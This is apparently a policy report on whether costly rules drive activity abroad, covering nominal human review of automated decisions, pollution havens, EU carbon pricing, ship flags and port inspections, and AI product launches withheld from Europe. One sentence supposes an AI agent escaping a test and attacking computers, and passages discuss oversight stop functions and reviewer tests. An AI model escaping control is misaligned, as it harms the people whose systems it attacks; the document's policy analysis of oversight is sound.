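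Some reviews outside the laboratory are plainly nominal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time for anyone to exercise medical judgement, though Cigna defended the process as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures.

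The Cigna figure also supports the reply to Green that regulators can test whether a reviewer has the necessary competence and authority. They can check how long each review takes, what information the reviewer sees and whether managers punish people for disagreeing with the software. The override rate is of little use without knowing how many decisions are wrong, because a reviewer who overturns 1% of decisions may be excellent if 1% are wrong but is careless if 10% are.

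Planting errors gives a clearer answer, because the regulator knows which decisions are wrong. If a regulator adds 50 faulty rejections to a month's cases, the review is real if the reviewer catches 45 of them and nominal if the reviewer catches five. Anthropic ran a test like this with a plainly dangerous command, and most of its paid testers failed. Green similarly proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

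Baum and Laux caution that nobody has established how much a reviewer must reduce risk for oversight to count as effective. Without that threshold, it is hard to judge whether a mediocre reviewer is effective, though it is still easy to tell that one who approves everything is not. They also suggest that someone independent look for patterns across many decisions, which would help where the person approving individual cases is too involved in the process to be critical.

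### Less supervision or less regulation?

The effect of a nominal reviewer on supervision depends on how the company made decisions before. If its software already decided alone, adding the reviewer reduces the company's duties without reducing supervision. If employees used to decide for themselves and now approve whatever the software recommends, supervision has fallen, but the company still complies with a law that only requires a human presence.

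The effect on human oversight also depends on which duty the company avoids. An employer that stays outside Local Law 144 avoids a bias audit and a notice, neither of which puts a person in charge of the tool. A lender that avoids Article 22 can deny rejected applicants a human review that might have changed the result, so adding a nominal reviewer can reduce real supervision.

On current evidence, nominal review mostly produces less regulated products. None of the studies shows a company removing a working human check to qualify for one of these exemptions, and a company would have little reason to, since having a person involved helps it qualify. The exemptions may even lead some employers to give managers a real say. The greater danger is that a company replaces human judgement with software to save money and keeps an employee in the process mainly so that the law still treats the decisions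 as human.

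## Do costly pollution rules move production to laxer countries?

Strict pollution rules do push some production abroad, but usually a small share, and some industries move far more readily than others. The evidence on relocation is better here than for almost any other kind of rule, because rich countries have regulated factory pollution for more than fifty years and economists have compared the results across many countries and industries, often with data on what companies spent to comply. Pollution rules are also harder to evade than some rules on AI. A lender may be able to escape a rule on automated decisions by paying someone to click "confirm", but a smelter has no such easy way around a pollution rule, so if complying is too expensive, its owner may prefer to make the metal in a country with weaker rules.

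Most pollution rules are location-based. An emissions limit applies to a country's factories and not to the goods sold there, so a company can escape it by moving production abroad.

### Two rival predictions

The pollution haven hypothesis is that when richer countries tighten their rules, polluting production moves to poorer countries with weaker ones. Companies in the strict country have to pay for filters and cleaner fuel, so foreign rivals that don't can charge less and take their customers.

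The Porter hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter, holds that strict rules can prompt innovations that offset the cost of compliance. For example, a factory that has to stop releasing a solvent may find it can capture and reuse it. One objection is that a company interested in profit would have done so already. Porter and Claas van der Linde, who set out the argument in 1995, thought that companies often overlook such savings until a rule makes them look.

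Early studies mostly found no sign of pollution havens, and a few found that industries with high pollution-control costs were leading exporters. Some researchers attributed these results to Porter's mechanism, but Levinson and Taylor (2008) argued in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* that faulty measurement was a more likely explanation.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Countries with strict rules also differ from laxer ones in other ways that affect trade. Between 1977 and 1986, the American manufacturing sectors that spent most on pollution control had higher net imports (imports minus exports) from Canada than the sectors that spent least, but lower net imports from Mexico. This was probably because Canada had the natural resources that many dirty industries need, while Mexico had cheap labour, which suits cleaner work such as assembly. If pollution rules had been the main influence,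 the pattern should have been reversed, since Canada was richer and presumably had stricter rules.

Governments may also impose the strictest rules on industries that can't leave. A study that includes many such industries will find strict rules and little movement, even if the same rules would drive out a more mobile business.

Figures for a sector's average pollution control costs can be misleading because the average also changes when industries close. Suppose a sector consists of two industries of equal size, one spending 2% of its value added on pollution control and the other 10%, for an average of 6%. A new law raises these costs to 3% and 15%, and the dirtier industry closes because it can't compete with imports. The sector's average cost falls to 3% as imports rise, even though the law raised costs for both industries.

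Levinson and Taylor followed about 130 sectors over time and compared changes in each sector's costs with changes in its net imports, which removes the influence of constant factors such as a sector's need for ore. They then replaced the reported costs with predictions based on where each sector's factories were in 1977. States set much of American environmental policy, and they tend to respond to their pollution levels and their residents' incomes. So if other industries' pollution changed in the states where papermakers were concentrated, papermakers' costs could change for reasons unrelated to foreign competition in paper.

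With this method, a 1% rise in pollution-control costs increased net imports by about 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. The table shows the implied effects for an average sector, in millions of dollars.

| | Mexico | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average annual imports | 50 | 336 |
| Growth in two-way trade, 1977–86 | 154 | 601 |
| Extra net imports due to pollution-control costs, using reported costs | 6 | 53 |
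| The same, using predicted costs | 14 | 79 |

The higher estimates amount to about a tenth of the growth in trade. They are less reliable than they appear, because the predictions failed a standard statistical test of whether they were free of other influences. But both methods find an effect in the direction the pollution haven hypothesis predicts.

Some sectors also differ widely from the average. In the 20 sectors whose costs rose most, the simpler method implies $302 million of extra net imports from Canada, about half the growth in those sectors' trade with Canada. Levinson and Taylor caution that an average effect may not apply to extreme cases, so this figure is only a rough guide.

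Rising net imports don't prove that a factory moved, since an American company can lose sales to a foreign factory that already exists. According to *Pollution Havens* (2022), several studies find that stricter American policy raises net imports, but they don't examine how and where it affects foreign production.

Reviews of the wider literature reach a similar conclusion. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, summarises seven reviews published between 2004 and 2021, the latest by Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor. The reviews report some evidence that regulation reduces exports of pollution-intensive goods, increases imports of them and encourages investment abroad, but little direct evidence that dirty production moves from rich countries to poor ones. The World Bank went further in 2020, writing that strict rules had not led to large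 relocations.

### Lead from American car batteries

Tanaka and colleagues offer a counterexample. In January 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. The change mainly affected plants that melt down used car batteries to recover the lead. Average lead levels fell by about 44% where the air had exceeded the new limit.

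American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test places the break in the trend between May and August 2009. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 62% from 2003 to 2008 and by 243% over the next five years. In similar Mexican industries, growth fell from 78% to slightly below zero over the same periods, so a general boom can't explain the increase.

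Most battery recycling nevertheless stayed in the United States. Of 15 plants operating in 2007, 10 were still open at the end of 2014, and a new one had opened in South Carolina. The country's output of lead from recycled batteries fell by 13%.

The effect on health in Mexico was more serious than one might expect from that figure. Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a recycling plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away. After the American rule changed, the share born weighing less than 2.5 kg rose by 2 percentage points more in the nearer group than in the farther one, from 9.5% beforehand. In government hospitals that mainly serve poorer families, the difference was 4.8 points, from 12.8% beforehand. Other hospitals showed no significant effect.

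These health estimates are high compared with most studies of pollution and birth weight. Nobody systematically measured airborne lead near the Mexican plants, which were outside Mexico City. But recycling plants emit a lot of lead, and the increase began in 2009, when the exports did. The comparison also covers mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, which rules out many other explanations.

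The cost of complying doesn't seem to have been enormous. One estimate was $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants, an average of under $700,000 each. Older plants may have faced much larger bills. Some owners may also have been close to moving anyway, since Johnson Controls, a large car-parts company, had built a recycling plant in Mexico in 2004. A modest cost can be enough to move production when a company already has a suitable plant across the border.

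### Carbon permits in Europe

The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, requires power stations and large factories to hand over a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can buy and sell permits, and the EU limits the total. A factory outside the EU needs none, so companies and governments worried about carbon leakage, in which emissions fall in Europe but rise elsewhere.

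Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared French manufacturers covered by the EU Emissions Trading System with similar ones that weren't, before and after it started. The covered companies cut emissions by 14% in the first phase, which ended in 2007, and by 16% in the second, which ended in 2012, with no detectable fall in output or employment. They also didn't import more of their materials or switch to imports whose production emitted more carbon, as they might have if they were outsourcing their dirtiest work.

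*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) looked for relocation within 1,122 multinationals, 261 of them covered by the system. Such companies should find it easiest to shift production, since they already have sites in several countries. Between 2007 and 2014, the covered companies' European emissions fell relative to the others', but their emissions elsewhere did not rise significantly. The results rule out leakage above 14%. The study tracks emissions only within each company, so it would not detect a European steelmaker losing customers to an unrelated foreign one.

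Both studies cover a period when staying in Europe was cheap. Permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007, and for much of the second phase they cost between €8 and €15. Manufacturers also received most of their permits free. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes, permits cost €15 and the factory gets 90,000 free. It pays €150,000 instead of €1.5 million. Cutting one more tonne still saves €15, so the factory has the same reason to reduce emissions, but the owner saves only a tenth as much by leaving. A plant that closes also generally loses its free permits, which is another reason to stay.

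Colmer and colleagues leave free permits out of their main analysis, partly because in theory these permits don't change what a company gains by cutting another tonne of emissions. That is reasonable for a study of emissions but less so for a study of relocation, because an owner deciding whether to close a factory will consider the total cost of compliance, which free permits reduce.

The French companies seem to have cut emissions by investing in cleaner equipment, which is close to Porter's prediction. Colmer and colleagues explain this with a model in which cleaner equipment has a high upfront cost but is cheaper to run. Suppose a new furnace costs 100 and would save 80 in fuel over its lifetime. A company wouldn't buy it, but it will if a carbon price adds another 40 to the saving. Its running costs then fall, and in later years it may look more productive than before. But it has still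 spent 100 to save 80 in fuel, so the rule has cost it at least 20.

Other studies did find some movement. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite research in which the trading system led some German companies to invest more abroad, mainly a small group with less capital tied up in factories. In Italy, it slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries and had a larger effect on production at foreign subsidiaries. Neither study tracked emissions by location, so the companies may have invested abroad for reasons other than avoiding the permits.

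### Charging for carbon at the border

The low leakage found so far may not last, because it depends on market conditions that rising permit prices could change, according to World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*. The EU also plans to withdraw free permits from the industries most exposed to foreign competition, which would raise their costs further.

The EU's answer is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity for the carbon emitted in producing them. If making a tonne of foreign steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and EU permits cost €70 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge is €140. If the foreign mill has paid a carbon price of €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the charge falls to €100. A European steelmaker therefore can't avoid the carbon price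 by moving abroad and shipping its steel back. For these goods, the charge in effect turns a location-based rule into a market-access rule.

After a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions, the charge began to apply to goods imported from 1 January 2026. Importers don't have to pay yet, because the certificates they need for 2026 go on sale in February 2027. The charge will be small at first and will rise as the EU phases out free permits for these goods by 2034. No one will be able to tell for several years whether the mechanism prevents relocation.

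The mechanism has gaps that also matter for oversight mandates. It doesn't refund the carbon price on exports, so a European steelmaker selling in Brazil is still at a disadvantage. A foreign mill with one clean furnace and one dirty one can send its clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, much as an AI company could offer a supervised agent only where the law requires it. A manufacturer can also avoid the charge by turning foreign steel into washing machines before shipping them to Europe, because the charge doesn't yet cover most finished products. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to some of them.

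### Labour standards

Labour rules raise the same worry. In 1996 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, found no evidence that countries with weak basic labour rights had better export records. In 2002 David Kucera, an economist at the International Labour Organization, compared countries' labour rights with the foreign investment they received. He found no solid evidence that investors preferred weak standards, and if anything they preferred stronger ones.

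These comparisons have the same weakness as the early pollution studies. Countries that protect workers' rights also tend to have stable governments and educated workers, which attract investors. William Olney (2013) instead studied changes in countries' rules on dismissing employees, and found that weaker protection attracted more investment from American multinationals, especially investment of the more mobile kinds. The results differ partly because the studies cover different rules. A ban on forced labour costs most multinationals little, but a rule that makes dismissals expensive can affect almost any employer.

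Enforcement matters as well as the text of the law. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati (2013) found that countries' labour standards tended to fall together, and that the pattern was clearer in how governments treated workers in practice than in their laws. A company may therefore find a cheaper location where the laws are as strict as those at home but less strictly enforced.

### What makes an industry move

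The cost of pollution control alone is a poor predictor of whether production moves. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that pollution control was a small part of total costs in most industries, and that the industries with the highest pollution control costs were also the least able to move. Once they allowed for this, they found that higher costs increased imports, both from developing countries and in polluting industries that could move easily.

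In Levinson and Taylor's data, pollution control cost the average American sector about 1.2% of its value added, and the most affected sector nearly 12%. Once a company had built a stop button for an AI agent, keeping it would probably cost an amount near the bottom of that range. Requiring human approval of every action could cost far more than 12%, which would give companies a stronger reason to move than most factories have had.

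An industry can move more easily when it has little money tied up in buildings and heavy equipment. Shipping is an extreme case, because an owner can register a ship under another country's flag without moving the business. Running a trained AI model is also quite mobile, since a company can copy the model to rented computers abroad. Training the largest models is harder to move because it requires enormous data centres with reliable power, and skilled staff who may not want to emigrate.

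Transport costs protect some local producers. Cement is heavy and cheap, so a distant factory has trouble competing even if it does not control its pollution. Used batteries and refined lead are easier to ship, which Tanaka and colleagues suggest may make battery recycling an unusual case. Sending an AI system's output across a border costs almost nothing, so in this respect software is more exposed to relocation than factories are.

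The comparison with pollution rules does not hold for market-access rules, such as the AI Act's duties on companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU. The pollution evidence is more relevant to location-based duties, such as those the Act places on European employers that use these systems. It would also be relevant to California's proposals on training and testing if they covered only work done in the state.

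The damage from relocation also depends on how far the harm travels. When battery recycling moved to Mexico, Americans near the old plants still got cleaner air, while Mexican families bore the harm. Carbon dioxide warms the planet wherever a factory emits it, so moving the factory can cancel the benefit. Testing AI agents is more like emitting carbon, because an agent that escapes from a test abroad can attack computers in the country whose rules its developer avoided.

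## How did ports limit shipowners' escape to lax flags?

A shipowner can switch to a laxer country's rules by registering a ship there. If strict rules always drove business to the laxest place, shipping should be one of the worst cases. Ports have limited the harm by doing their own inspections of foreign ships, whatever flag they fly.

### Choosing a flag

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, called its flag state. That country is responsible for the ship's safety, pollution and working conditions wherever it sails. Many flag states delegate ship surveys to classification societies, private organisations that certify ships. Some countries register only ships with a real connection to them, such as a local owner, while open registries accept ships from almost anywhere.

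The three largest ship registries are all open to foreign owners. At the start of 2026, Liberia had 447 million tonnes of carrying capacity on its register, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Together they held roughly 45% of the world's total. Most of the owners are based elsewhere. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, and 88% of it was under foreign flags in January 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), compared with 70% worldwide.

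Lower taxes and wages are a large part of the appeal of lax flags. In 2011 the US Maritime Administration estimated that an American-flagged ship cost about $20,000 a day to run, compared with about $7,500 for a foreign-flagged one. Crew costs made up almost 90% of the difference, because American-flagged ships must employ mostly American crews. The United States is an expensive case, and the estimate doesn't measure what owners save by neglecting safety. But an owner who puts off repairs can charge less than one who doesn't, and a flag state that earns fees from registration has some reason to be lenient about safety.

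### How port inspections work

In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU). The agreement now covers most of Europe's coast and Canada, and other regions have similar agreements.

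Port inspectors enforce international treaties rather than their own country's law. They apply the treaties even to ships from countries that never signed them, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in one of those countries.

Before a ship arrives, a shared database rates its risk from its type, age, flag, classification society, operator and inspection history. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, and low-risk ships every two or three years. A ship needs a flag with a good record to count as low-risk, so a reputable flag saves the shipowner time in port.

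An inspector then boards the ship and checks its certificates and general condition. If something seems wrong, the inspector examines the ship in more detail and may test equipment or watch the crew run a drill. The owner can fix minor faults later, but if the ship is unsafe to sail, the port detains it until the owner makes repairs. The owner of a ship that earns $20,000 a day loses $100,000 in a five-day detention, plus the cost of repairs.

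The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 9,879 of them and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18% of all inspections. Fire safety was the most common problem.

The last resort is a ban from every port in the region. Members issued 45 bans from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 33 followed repeated detentions, 11 were for ships that were allowed to sail to a repair yard but didn't arrive, and one was for a ship that left port while under detention. A first ban lasts at least three months, and later ones are longer.

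### Ranking the flags

The Paris MoU also publishes the results for each ship and ranks flags on a White, Grey or Black List. The ranking compares a flag's detentions over three years with a yardstick of 7% of inspections, and allows for chance. For N inspections and p = 0.07, the two limits are:

- Black List: more than N × p + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × p × (1 − p)) detentions;
- White List: fewer than N × p − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × p × (1 − p)) detentions.

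Flags between the two limits go on the Grey List. Inspectors checked Panamanian ships 5,731 times, so the yardstick allows 401 detentions, and the limits are 369 and 433. Panama had 338 detentions, which is below the lower limit and puts it on the White List. The table gives the Paris MoU figures for some flags from 2023 to 2025, and the detention rates calculated from them.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | List |
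| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The ten Black List flags accounted for about 5% of inspections but a fifth of detentions. The big open registries have detention rates much closer to Denmark's than to Cameroon's, so an open registry isn't necessarily lax. The White List standard is fairly generous, though. Its yardstick is a 7% detention rate, so Panama qualifies with a rate well above the average.

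Detention rates are also an imperfect measure of how well flag states supervise their ships. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, and flag states with older ships will have higher rates even if their supervision is equally good. Inspectors in different ports may disagree about which faults justify detention.

Registries seem to care about their ranking. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) describes the largest ones as competing on compliance and their White List record. This is a trade magazine's view of an industry it covers, but Panama's behaviour fits it. While on the Grey List, Panama introduced age limits for ships after finding that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers over 15 years old accounted for more than 70% of its detentions, according to Lloyd's List. It also removed tankers carrying sanctioned oil, and its fleet shrank by 1.9%. The age limits came too late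 to explain much of Panama's return to the White List in 2026, but a registry that depends on fees normally needs a reason to turn ships away.

Some flag states have tried to influence port inspectors. Shipping Telegraph's *Some flag states seek deals with port states to avoid ship detentions* reports that the Paris MoU called such attempts unacceptable. These attempts suggest that detentions hurt flag states' business.

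### Did inspections make ships safer?

The direct evidence that port inspections made ships safer is decent but incomplete. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that the number of faults fell by more than half by a ship's next inspection. Part of that fall could be luck, since a ship inspected in an unusually bad month will probably look better next time. Inspections also seem to reduce very serious accidents, such as sinkings, but an effect on lesser accidents has been harder to find.

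The Tokyo MoU, which covers much of Asia and the Pacific, made 35,546 inspections in 2025. World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* repeats the MoU's claim that accident rates have fallen and are strongly correlated with detention rates. This is weak evidence that inspections made shipping safer, because navigation equipment and ship design improved over the same period and the MoU, as an inspection body, has an interest in that conclusion.

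In Europe, the Paris MoU's detention rate was 2.99% in 2019 and has stayed around 4% since 2022. The Paris MoU found no particular type of fault behind the rise and considers the rise a possible sign of falling standards. It could also mean that inspectors have become better at choosing which ships to board.

Some owners respond to inspections by changing flags. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, used six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag or classification society, as were ships that had done so before. This fits with owners trying to lower their risk rating, but it doesn't prove that motive, because registries also expel bad ships, and old ships often change flag when their owner sells them.

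Shipowners gain less from changing flags because each ship keeps the same identification number for life, so a detention in Rotterdam stays on its record. The new flag can improve one part of the ship's risk rating, but inspectors still come aboard and see the same defects, such as rusty fire doors.

An owner can also send a bad ship to less demanding ports, though it is hard to tell how often this happens. The detention rate under the Black Sea countries' inspection agreement was 9.07% in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. That is about twice the Paris rate, but worse ships may be gathering in the Black Sea, or the inspectors there may be stricter.

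Port inspections haven't stopped owners from using foreign flags, and they weren't meant to. An inspector can detain a ship if the crew hasn't received the wages in their contracts, but can't require Danish wages for a Filipino sailor on a Liberian ship. Owners keep most of the savings on wages and tax, but find it harder to save money on safety if they need to use well-inspected ports.

### Double hulls

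Port inspections enforce standards that most countries have already accepted. In 1990 the United States went further and unilaterally imposed a new standard.

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. The ship had a single hull, so only one layer of steel separated the cargo from the sea. A double-hulled tanker has a second layer, with a gap of up to a couple of metres between the two, and can survive many groundings and minor collisions without losing oil. Double hulls cost more to build and maintain.

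The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in August 1990, required double hulls on new tankers operating in American waters, whatever their flag. It also set a timetable for retiring single-hull tankers between 1995 and 2010, depending on size and age. A Greek owner with a Liberian-flagged ship couldn't avoid the requirement by reflagging it in Panama. The owner had to use a double-hulled ship, stop serving the United States or use one of the exemptions. The main exemption let some single-hull tankers continue until 2015 if they unloaded at an offshore deepwater port or transferred their oil to smaller ships well out at sea.

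A National Research Council study of 17 tanker designs found that none was best in every kind of accident, but that double hulls were among the best value for money, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, followed the American law with its own rule in March 1992. The IMO rule covered tankers ordered from July 1993 and allowed one alternative design that the United States refused to accept.

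Many people in the industry predicted that tankers would avoid American ports. Shell announced in 1990 that it would stop sending its own tankers to most of them. It objected mainly to the Act's liability rules, which could make an owner pay unlimited damages after a spill. Fears rose again in 1994, when owners had to prove that they could pay for a spill and the usual insurers refused to provide the guarantees. Some expected oil imports to halt at the deadline on 28 December. New insurers provided the guarantees, and tankers kept coming to American ports.

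American oil imports rose from about 8 million barrels a day in 1990 to 11.5 million in 2000, so there was clearly no boycott, although some of the oil came by pipeline from Canada and imports might have grown even faster without the law. Individual companies could stay away, as Shell did, because others were willing to take the business.

Owners had years before they had to retire existing tankers, which made it cheaper to stay in the American market. Complying was an even easier decision for new ships. A tanker lasts 20 to 30 years, so an owner who ordered a single-hulled one in 1991 would have lost access to the world's largest oil importer for much of the ship's life, while a double-hulled tanker could trade anywhere. This is a particularly strong case of the Brussels effect, since owners can't remove the second hull when the ship sails to a country that doesn't require it.

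Double hulls were the industry standard by 1998, meaning the standard for new ships, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). Only a few per cent of the world's tanker capacity had double hulls in 1990, and roughly half did by 2002. According to the publisher's description of this Marine Board study, nearly all tankers were expected to have them by about 2020.

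Two accidents in Europe sped up the phase-out of single-hull tankers. The *Erika*, a single-hull tanker under the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The EU and the IMO then brought forward their phase-outs, with a final date of 2015. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, a single-hull tanker under the Bahamian flag, sank off Spain and spilled around 63,000 tonnes. From October 2003 the EU barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports and moved the final date for other single-hull tankers to 2010. The IMO adopted a similar timetable in December 2003 but let flag states keep some ships in service until 2015.

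The phase-outs levelled competition slowly. Owners could no longer undercut rivals by ordering cheaper new single-hull tankers, but those with old ones could still offer them at a discount wherever ports accepted them. Many of these ships ended up on Asian routes. In December 2007 a drifting crane barge punctured one off South Korea, spilling more than 10,000 tonnes of oil. Some of the risk therefore moved to other routes, though the fleet of old ships was shrinking.

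### Tankers that don't need European ports

The *Prestige* was carrying oil from the Baltic to Asia when its hull failed. A ban on single-hull tankers in Spanish ports would not have kept it away from the Spanish coast, because it wasn't going to a Spanish port. Under the law of the sea, foreign ships generally have a right to sail past a country's coast, and the country can rarely stop them just for being in poor condition.

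Traders have used this gap to get around sanctions on Russian oil. In December 2022 the EU banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude, and the G7 countries barred their companies from shipping or insuring crude sold to other buyers for more than $60 a barrel. Traders responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. A tanker can load near St Petersburg, sail through Danish waters and deliver its oil to India or China without calling at a port that enforces the sanctions.

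European inspectors never board most of these ships. The Paris MoU says that they may be substandard and that they fall outside its regular inspections because they make no port calls. Russia, where many of them load, has been suspended from the agreement since May 2022. By October 2025 the EU had banned 557 ships from its ports, but a ban has little effect on an owner who had no plans to send the ship there.

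Flag registries have even less control over this fleet. When Panama or another registry removes a tanker, the owner looks for a more tolerant registry, and some ships fly the flag of a country that never registered them. The IMO is working on ship registration guidelines that might help with fraudulent registries, but UNCTAD describes the guidelines as non-mandatory. False flags are risky for the owner because a ship without a valid nationality loses some legal protection. Estonia used this in April 2025 to stop the *Kiwala*, a tanker on its way to load in Russia, and held it for about two weeks.

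Indian and Chinese ports inspect foreign ships for safety but generally haven't enforced Western sanctions, so a sanctioned tanker can still find a buyer there. In January 2025, however, Shandong Port Group, whose terminals handle a large share of China's imports of sanctioned oil, told its ports not to admit tankers under American sanctions. Unlike a ban from Rotterdam, this threatened the owners' income, because their customers were in Shandong.

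## Have AI companies moved, withheld products or complied?

Where AI rules already apply, the large developers have mostly stayed and said they will comply, though they have released some products late in Europe and kept others out. Where the cause of a European delay is known, it was privacy or competition law. No company has yet had to choose between adding the EU AI Act's override and stop functions and leaving the market, because those duties don't begin until December 2027. The delays are therefore better evidence of how AI companies respond to European regulation in general than of how they will respond to an oversight mandate.

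### Delays under privacy and competition law

| Product | Withheld | Company's explanation | Law at issue | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Italy, from the end of March 2023 | Order from Italy's privacy regulator | GDPR | Returned after four weeks, with an age check and new privacy notices |
| Google's Bard chatbot | EU, from May 2023 | Wanted to consult regulators first | GDPR | Released in July 2023 |
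| Meta AI assistant | EU, from June 2024 | Irish regulator's objection to training on users' posts | GDPR | Text-only version released in March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU, announced June 2024 | Sharing access with rivals could weaken privacy and security | Digital Markets Act | Released in spring 2025 |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | EU, announced July 2024 | Unpredictable regulation | GDPR | Licence still excluded European developers in April 2025 |

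In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU its models that handle images as well as text, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its dispute was over the GDPR, although the statement sounded like a complaint about the AI Act, published days earlier. Ireland's regulator had just asked Meta to stop training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, where the privacy law was nearly identical, because it saw less uncertainty there. Enforcement therefore seems to have mattered more to Meta's decision than the text of the law.

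The exclusion also put European developers at a disadvantage without keeping the models from European users. Meta's licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, but it let Europeans use products that others had built with the models. For example, a Texan company could build a photo-search tool on Llama and sell it in Lyon, but a company based in Lyon couldn't build one.

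Europeans with a Mac could use Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in October 2024, but iPhone owners had to wait until the following spring. The Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with their own, covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Since the AI was largely the same on both devices, neither the AI Act nor privacy law can easily explain the iPhone delay.

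### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's delays are more relevant to oversight, because some of the products it withheld act for the user with little supervision. Operator, an agent that used a web browser to do tasks such as booking tickets, became available to American subscribers in January 2025. On 21 February OpenAI extended it to Britain, Japan, India and other countries but left out the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025). In its announcement, which Ubergizmo (2025) quotes, OpenAI gave no reason and said only that it was "still working on" access there. LatestLY's *OpenAI Operator Now Available in EU, Switzerland, Iceland and More Regions* (2025) reports that Operator reached those countries on 13 March, 20 days after Britain.

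Its successor, ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI was still preparing access for Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list five more exclusions between May and September 2026, again without reasons.

| Feature | What it does | Launch in 2026 | Excluded at launch |
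| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer Use on Windows | Clicks and types in the user's programs | 29 May | EEA, UK, Switzerland |
| Record & Replay | Learns a task from a recorded demonstration | 18 June | EU, UK, Switzerland |
| Public publishing of Sites | Puts websites made with ChatGPT online | 9 July | EEA, UK, Switzerland |
| Computer History | Logs activity in apps and websites for later use | 13 August | EEA, UK, Switzerland |
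| Dots | Agents that keep working between conversations | 29 September | EEA, UK, Switzerland (Pro plan) |

These exclusions don't match the reach of the AI Act, which applies in neither Britain nor Switzerland. Both countries have privacy laws much like the EU's. Computer History and Record & Replay record what a person does on a computer, so privacy law is a likely reason for excluding at least those two products. It explains Operator less convincingly, because OpenAI released Operator in Britain before releasing it in the EU.

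OpenAI's dots come closest to the faster, less supervised agent in the earlier two-company example. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and the user decides what it may do without asking. OpenAI withheld dots from European customers on its Pro plan, but its notes list no such exclusion for the Business Premium plan. If OpenAI were worried about the AI Act's oversight duties, one would expect it to exclude business customers instead, since the Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems and exempts people who use them privately.

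In July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, another agent for long tasks, in every region it serves. Work lets the user approve important actions and always asks before completing a payment or reservation. EU oversight law probably doesn't explain why OpenAI sells Europeans this agent but withholds the less supervised one, because no EU oversight duty for such agents was in force. Even after December 2027, Article 14, which contains the override and stop duties, won't cover an agent that books restaurants, because that isn't a high-risk use.

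OpenAI's notes don't exclude South Korea from any of the five launches, even though a supervision duty is already in force there. This is only mild evidence that such a law doesn't keep agents out of a country, because the Korean duty is narrow and its penalties are small.

Some late launches have nothing to do with European law. In 2026 OpenAI released its health and personal finance features only in the United States, so customers in Brazil and Japan didn't get them either. A launch that leaves out only European countries is better evidence of a regulatory cause, but the delay may be trivial. Computer History, for example, reached European Pro users a week after its launch.

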